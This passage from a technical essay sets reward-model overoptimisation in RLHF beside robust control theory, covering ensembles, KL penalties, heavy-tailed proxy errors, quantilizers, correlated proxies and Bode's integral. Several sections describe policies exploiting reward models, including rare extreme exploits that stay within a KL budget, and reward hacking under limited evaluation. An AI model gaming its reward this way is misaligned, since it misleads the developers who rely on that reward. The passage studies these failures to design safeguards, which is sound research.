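Three existing ways of combining an ensemble's scores follow from this formula. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the average score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Developers had already subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average, but they chose the multiple by trial. The formula sets it to $1/(2\beta)$.

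Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1, and the other two detect a problem and score it −1. The average score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| Price $\beta$ | Exact score | Score from average and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

When the penalty on the adversary is lowest, the variance rule gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble does. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify this result. They still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

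They also treat reward as evidence that an answer is good and average over the uncertainty, which gives a version with the opposite sign, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This version *raises* the score of an uncertain answer, so a Bayesian treatment of the reward model does not guarantee caution, as the earlier proof about average rewards also suggested.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the penalties on the policy and on beliefs, though they note that the two values can differ. When they are the same, a developer who raises $\beta$ to keep the policy near its reference also makes it less cautious about disagreement between reward models. Separate values seem safer, since the reference policy doesn't determine how far to trust the reward model.

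The formula is only useful if the distribution is *calibrated*, meaning that its spread matches the reward model's actual errors. A standard reward model gives one number and no spread. Its training also treats a preference held with 51% confidence like one held with 99%, because both become the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording raters' confidence and training with the *Brier score*, which rewards accurate probabilities by measuring the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. But if all the reward models make the same mistake, their scores have no spread and the formula applies no penalty.

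The calculation treats each answer separately, so the adversary can use one reward model for the first answer and a different one for the second. Like the rectangular sets in the previous section, this can make the policy too cautious. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula but do not train a policy with it, so their paper doesn't show how much caution is useful in practice.

### When a small divergence allows a huge error

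The last term in the bound for penalised policies, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$, is infinite if very large errors are not rare enough under the reference policy, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can be a real danger. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

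The proof moves a little probability a long way out. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, which gives it an average of 2. A policy can raise the average to about 22 in either of these ways:

| Errors the policy makes more common | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
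| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

If the error is normally distributed with variance 1, by contrast, raising its average by 20 requires a divergence of at least 200.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where a policy produces an answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy. If the true value is light-tailed, those policies improve its average by at most a vanishing amount. Such a policy answers normally almost all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer whose proxy reward far exceeds its true value.

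These policies exist, but training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which could still raise the true value. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then get more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, while giving up some quality in its normal answers to stay within the target.

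Light tails restore a guarantee. If errors under the reference policy are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, choosing the best $\beta$ in the bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] \le s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} .$$

At a divergence of 2, the average overrating is at most $2s$, and at 50 it is at most $10s$. Much like an engineering margin, this bound turns a measurable change in the policy into a limit on harm. It holds even if the errors depend on true value, but it does not show that optimising the proxy improves the answers.

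Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. In their example, $V$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Answers with $V$ between −1 and 1 get an error with variance 4, and the rest get no error. If we keep only answers with very high proxy scores, nearly all of them are mediocre answers with large errors, and their average true value falls back to zero.

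Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

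Sampling can miss a one-in-100-million answer, so they also searched directly for text that Starling overrated. The best text they found was extremely improbable under the chatbot. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against catastrophically heavy tails in that model, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tails of the proxy are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

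Light tails do not explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, as in the example with mediocre answers. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

A developer can prevent the heavy-tail failure by capping the reward for any single answer. The cap is harmless when extreme scores are just mistakes, but not when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped in both directions, it has no reason to avoid the largest losses. For heavy-tailed beliefs about a reward, Hahami and colleagues suggest replacing the exponential average with CVaR. CVaR is finite for any distribution with a finite mean, but it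 lowers an answer's score only if the reward model's estimate for that answer is uncertain.

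## Limiting how hard a doubtful objective is optimised

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference, but the developer still has to decide how far it may move. Control engineers make a similar decision about *loop gain*, which is how strongly a controller responds to errors. They keep the gain low at frequencies where their model of the system is poor, because a strong response to a wrong prediction can destabilise the loop. The slow controller for the flexible beam was an extreme case. A developer can likewise optimise a proxy reward less strongly when the proxy is less reliable. Whether this is the same idea depends largely on whether anyone can calculate a safe strength before training.

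### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

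They optimised using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score well:

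$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

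Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

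Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy continues to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy could also contribute if they are, for instance, heavy-tailed, but independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline. If the true score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the error, half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in the true score, however high the proxy score goes.

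Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. The policy ended up closer to the original model, but its gold score was no higher than that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers explain that they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

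Later work found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to a human-written one. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

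### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit optimisation that comes with a proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A *$q$-quantilizer* ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$. It imitates the person when $q = 1$ and becomes an ordinary maximiser as $q$ approaches zero.

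Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does but the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction $q$ of the probability and scales up the rest, so it takes any action with probability $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

If the person's expected harm is 0.0001 and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

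Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, and in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy with a divergence of only 0.011 made some errors 100,000 times more common.

No policy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A policy can guarantee the bound for all possible harms only if it never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\gamma$ does, since all the harm might come from that action. Within this limit, the best policy gives as much probability as it can to the highest-ranked actions, as a quantilizer does.

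This makes quantilization a true worst-case design. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* describes it as a defence against an adversary with limited power to mislead the agent about its utility function. The same essay complains that designers can turn $q$ up or down "without clear guidance on how much optimization is safe". But guidance does follow if the designer knows the expected harm $\delta$ under the trusted distribution, in the same units as utility. Suppose that utility under $\gamma$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantilizer's worst-case value is then

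$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{\delta}{q},$$

which is highest at $q = \sqrt{2\delta}$. If $\delta = 0.005$, the best $q$ is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.9, compared with 0.495 for imitating the person.

The guarantee depends, among other things, on the trusted distribution being safe. A baseline harm of 0.02 with $q = 0.01$ gives a bound of 2, which is useless if the worst possible harm is 1. *When to use quantilization* argues that we can expect low baseline harm because, although teachers may forget to mention some failures, they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Checking this takes many observations, since even 30,000 actions without a harmful one would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful.

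Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with $q = 0.1$, it can be up to 10 billion times more likely than the person to take a harmful sequence of actions. The designer can instead apply one limit to the whole plan. But with $q = 0.01$ and a plan of 100 steps, an agent that spreads the limit evenly can make its preferred action only about 5% more likely at each step.

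A quantilizer loses the most performance when the best plans are ones people rarely think of. If the trusted distribution gives a brilliant plan a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

An agent that only has to do well might do so by building a maximiser to act for it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution $\gamma$ gives it a very low probability. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* replies that the probability may not stay low in a world full of intelligent quantilizers, where the tools to build a maximiser are easy to find. Both points follow from the bound, which is only as reliable as $\gamma$.

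### Rewarding answers less when reward models disagree

A quantilizer limits optimisation equally for every action, whereas an ensemble of reward models can limit it selectively, by lowering an answer's overall score when the models' individual scores for it differ.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a design like Gao's. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold judge, and each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The team combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

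With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score did not decline under the lowest-score and variance rules, even at $n = 12{,}500$, but it did under the plain average when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to remove it. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final score.

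Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for each task had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but gave different scores to the answers a policy produced after optimisation. The scores differed most between reward models built on different pretrained models.

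They then built ensembles of five. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

These ensembles used the average score. More cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference overall, and taking the lowest score generally did worse. Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which would have made the lowest or median score meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores for each pair towards zero.

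Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers that contained lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had them. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain a mistake. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so measuring disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

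Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Shared errors may also help explain why Coste and colleagues saw better results. Their judge was itself a reward model, so the experiment would not have revealed any error the judge shared with the proxies.

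*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures distance from ordinary answers instead of disagreement. Its reward model compresses each answer into an internal representation that keeps only what helps to predict people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers in this representation relative to the language model's answers before reinforcement learning. The method penalises such outliers during training, which Miao and colleagues prove is equivalent to optimising a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

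A developer can use the same distance to decide when to stop training. If ordinary answers are normally distributed in the representation, the developer can set a threshold that only 1% of them would exceed. If a much larger share of answers exceeds it during training, that suggests the policy is exploiting the reward model. This check could catch errors that every member of an ensemble shares, provided that the answers look unusual. But the compression may remove evidence of a harm that raters never noticed, because that evidence doesn't help predict their preferences.

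### Is optimisation strength a kind of gain?

Lowering the gain and limiting optimisation both sacrifice some performance on the nominal problem to tolerate more error. For a linear loop, though, a theorem gives the point at which instability begins. Doyle could calculate from the equations of his plant that a 1% rise in gain would bring the loop to the edge of instability. Tests with small signals also show how a linear plant will respond to larger ones, because its response is proportional to the signal.

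Nothing comparable connects a reward model's accuracy on familiar answers to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only by consulting the gold model, and the result of such a measurement depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies as their judge. When they replaced it with a separate language model, they found more cases in which further optimisation made answers worse, so a developer who relied on the original judge would have set the limit on optimisation too high.

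Too much gain and too much optimisation also have different consequences. Errors in an unstable linear loop grow without limit, whereas the average gold score in Gao's experiments fell gradually. Reducing optimisation to zero returns the reference policy, but an unstable plant needs some minimum gain to stay under control. Doyle's loop also failed when the gain fell by about 7%.

Engineers lower the gain only at the frequencies where their model is poor. The closest parallel is with methods that optimise less only where the reward is doubtful. Using a single KL coefficient is more like lowering the gain at every frequency, because it penalises all departures from the reference equally, including ones that people would clearly welcome. Penalties for disagreement or unusual answers are more selective, but they also have no proved boundary, and they fail if the reward model is confidently wrong.

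### Setting the limit before training

A developer could use Gao's curves to set a limit in advance. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so the developer could measure the peak for small reward models and predict it for a larger one. They would still need a trustworthy judge for the small models. The trend may also break if policies become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which Gao and colleagues thought their models could not do.

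The amount of preference data provides another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

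$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

The data matter because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data provide no information about other answers, so at best the policy can choose the highest of about $2pM$ random draws. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with $\log(pM)$. If $p = 0.01$, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log(1 + 2pM)$ from 5.3 to 9.9, but raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

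They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better than $\log M$.

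This helps in planning how much data to collect, but it isn't yet a margin. Nobody has measured $p$ for real prompts. The experimenters also used the gold model to find each peak, so they tested how high the peak was, not whether $\log(pM)$ predicts where it occurs. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain but doesn't show when the policy starts to do harm. The proof that this limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward.

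In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) come closer to a margin that a developer can calculate. They call a proxy *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive much as people do. The proxy may be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

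Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. It measures change by the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend on each state and action. To derive such a bound, scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so

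$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The policy is certain to improve on the base policy if its proxy gain is larger than the square root. For a single decision with a normally distributed proxy, this shows how strongly a quantilizer can optimise at each level of correlation:

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed to guarantee improvement |
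|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

Like a gain margin, this limit comes from a theorem and a property that people can estimate before they optimise anything.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF. Penalising changes in the states and actions that a policy visits gave higher true reward in every environment than the usual penalty on changes in its choice of action. Small changes in each action can eventually lead an agent to very different states, yet may barely increase the usual penalty. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version. In practice a neural network has to estimate the divergence, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained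 policies.

The main difficulty is estimating $r$ when the true reward includes rare disasters. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except for one action in a million, which loses 1,000 standard deviations of proxy reward. The true correlation is about 0.71, but a developer who checks 10,000 ordinary actions has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster and measuring a correlation of 1. If the disastrous actions have high proxy scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.0001$ could choose one 1% of the time. It would then lose an average of 10 standard deviations from disasters and gain about 4 from everything else.

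## Tradeoffs that no design can avoid

The methods described so far all give up some performance in return for protection. In feedback loops, no design can avoid part of this loss, as Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, proved in the 1940s. His result raises the question of whether a similar law applies to agents with uncertain objectives.

### Bode's integral

The *sensitivity function* $S(j\omega)$ is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance at frequency $\omega$. In terms of the loop transfer function $L$, it is $S = 1/(1+L)$. Where $|S| = 0.1$, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and where $|S| = 2$, it doubles it. Bode's integral is

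$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the loop's *unstable poles*. A pole at $p = 2$, for instance, describes a motion that grows like $e^{2t}$ if nobody intervenes. If the loop has no unstable poles, the integral is zero.

Because of the logarithm, a controller that halves disturbances over one band of frequencies must double them over another band of the same width, or raise them by about 7% over a band ten times as wide. An unstable pole adds a positive amount to the integral, so the loop must amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them. This holds for every controller that stabilises the loop, whether an engineer tuned it by hand or computed it with LQG or H-infinity methods. The main conditions are that the loop is linear, has a single feedback signal, and has a response that falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies.

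In the first Bode Lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) told control engineers to take this result more seriously. The published version, Stein (2003), calls the integral a conservation law and the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can dig out of one place only by piling it up in another. Engineers call this tradeoff the *waterbed effect*. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) proves a related version for unstable plants.

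A design outside the theorem's conditions can sometimes avoid part of the tradeoff. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) describes a controller that uses time delays to cancel repeating disturbances. It can suppress wider frequency bands without the usual penalty, although a tradeoff remains over part of its range.

### Available bandwidth

Stein points out that a real control loop follows its design precisely only up to some frequency, which he calls the *available bandwidth*, $\Omega_a$. Above $\Omega_a$, the designer can ensure only that the loop's response dies away, which leaves $|S|$ close to 1. All the suppression and amplification therefore have to fit below $\Omega_a$. The designer can't make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over infinitely many frequencies, because even a thin layer requires the loop to follow its design precisely at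 all of them.

With one unstable pole $p$, the lowest possible peak comes from spreading the amplification evenly, which gives $|S| = e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}$. Stein applied this to a person balancing a stick on one hand. The stick's unstable pole is $\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\ell$ is the stick's length, and he put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12, the results are:

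| Stick length | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Lowest possible peak of $\lvert S\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 13 |

The loop transfer function comes within $1/|S|$ of $-1$, the edge of instability. When someone balances a very short stick on their hand, $|S|$ is large and this distance is small, so even a small error in the hand's movement is enough to make the stick fall.

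### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. At subsonic speeds its lift acted well ahead of its centre of gravity, so any upward pitch of the nose tended to keep growing. In the worst conditions, the aircraft's unstable pole was at about 6 radians per second, so an uncorrected error doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein estimated that the sensors, computers, actuators, airflow and airframe limited the available bandwidth to 40 radians per second.

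An even spread would give a peak of $e^{6\pi/40} \approx 1.6$. But that design amplifies disturbances at every frequency, and the point of feedback is to reduce them somewhere. Stein therefore let $|S|$ rise in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, and then stay at a constant peak $M$ up to $\Omega_a$. Bode's integral becomes $\Omega_a \ln M - \Omega_1 = \pi p$, so

$$M = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

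With useful control up to 3 radians per second, $M$ is about 1.75. When Stein turned this idealised shape into a buildable controller, its phase margin was 35 degrees, below the 45 degrees that the military specification required.

Several design teams that had used modern computer methods argued for a long time before agreeing that the limit was real. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the specification. Measurements in flight closely matched Stein's calculation. As a rule of thumb, he recommended an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

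*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) checked this account against NASA's detailed models of the X-29. The integral held exactly. For a model with its pole at 3.05, numerically integrating the log sensitivity gave $3.05\pi$. The figure of 40 was also reasonable, but Stein's explanation of it was wrong. The airframe's bending began at about 70 radians per second, not 40, and the computer was fast enough. The main limit was an actuator that began to lag at about 20, and the control law partly compensated for the lag. In one backup controller, the available bandwidth was about 25 for the basic loop, 16 with the sensor and filters included, and 40 with the compensation added.

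Stein treated available bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone. Grauer showed that it also depends on the controller, so a designer knows the total amount of "dirt" exactly but not how much bandwidth is available to spread it over. For the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, an estimate based on the hardware was too optimistic. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

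### A cost and a conserved quantity

Robust designs usually perform worse on the nominal model than the controller optimized for it, which by definition no other controller can beat there. Likewise, a policy that does well under many reward functions can't score higher on the nominal reward than the policy optimized for that reward. But the loss in performance can be zero, as it was for a worst-case planner facing equal errors everywhere, and a designer who hasn't reached the optimum may be able to improve both robustness and performance. Bode's integral is a much stronger result because its total is the same for good and bad controllers.

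The loss of usefulness attributed to safety training is often called an "alignment tax". *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports a training method that achieves better combinations of safety and usefulness than ordinary fine-tuning does. This result implies that a given gain in safety does not always require the same loss of usefulness. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

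For RLHF, researchers at Apple have calculated where the real limit lies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the best policy for a KL penalty $\lambda$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$. The reward is therefore $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Averaging this under $\pi$ and under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and subtracting gives

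$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

Before any training, a developer can estimate both this gain and the divergence it requires from about a thousand sample answers per prompt. The developer can then tell whether a better algorithm is worth looking for, much as Stein's calculation could have ended the argument over the X-29. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-$n$ sampling came close to the limit, while three common training methods fell well short of it.

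The limit applies to the reward the developer optimises, which may not be the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the loss in true reward when the proxy is wrong. The loss depends on $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is the proxy's error and $\lambda$ is the penalty, so halving the penalty squares this factor.

Another loss comes from choosing the objective too early. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares a policy trained for one objective with an ideal system that learns the objective first and then picks the best answer. Training for one objective works well if that objective is right and stays the same, but loses value if the objective at deployment is uncertain. Giving the system more information would reduce that loss, but not the total in Bode's integral.

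### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a tradeoff that is directly about objectives. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that mentions only some of them. The theorem has these premises:

- The person's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the proxy rises continuously with every attribute it mentions.
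- Resources are limited. A function $C$, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero.
- The feasible states that give the person at least any chosen level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

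Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls to any given level if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, no matter which algorithm the robot uses.

For example, let $a$ be advertising revenue and $d$ the well-being of a community. The utility is $a + d$, the constraint is $e^a + e^d \le 2$, and the proxy is $a$ alone.

| Well-being $d$ | Highest possible revenue $a$ | Utility |
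|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

Revenue can never exceed 0.694, but the robot keeps sacrificing well-being for ever smaller gains.

Optimising the proxy may help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total utility of 16. Moving all four to 5 raises utility to 20. If the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero, utility falls to 14.1.

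One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Another is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a negligible gain, so a maximin designer would switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing. Small changes then make the person better off if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources they require. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best state if utility and the constraint have suitable shapes.

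The second remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person can respond. This requirement resembles the limit that available bandwidth places on a controller, since a correction that arrives too late is of little use. But the theorem is not a conservation law. It assumes that resources are limited, and a designer can't calculate when the losses will begin without knowing about the omitted attributes.

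*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The 2026 paper argues that AI agents will do the same whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective, and that the problem grows as agents get more tools. The second claim assumes without proof that aspects of quality grow combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation grows at most linearly. This assumption is plausible for some tasks.

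### Wrong and learned rewards

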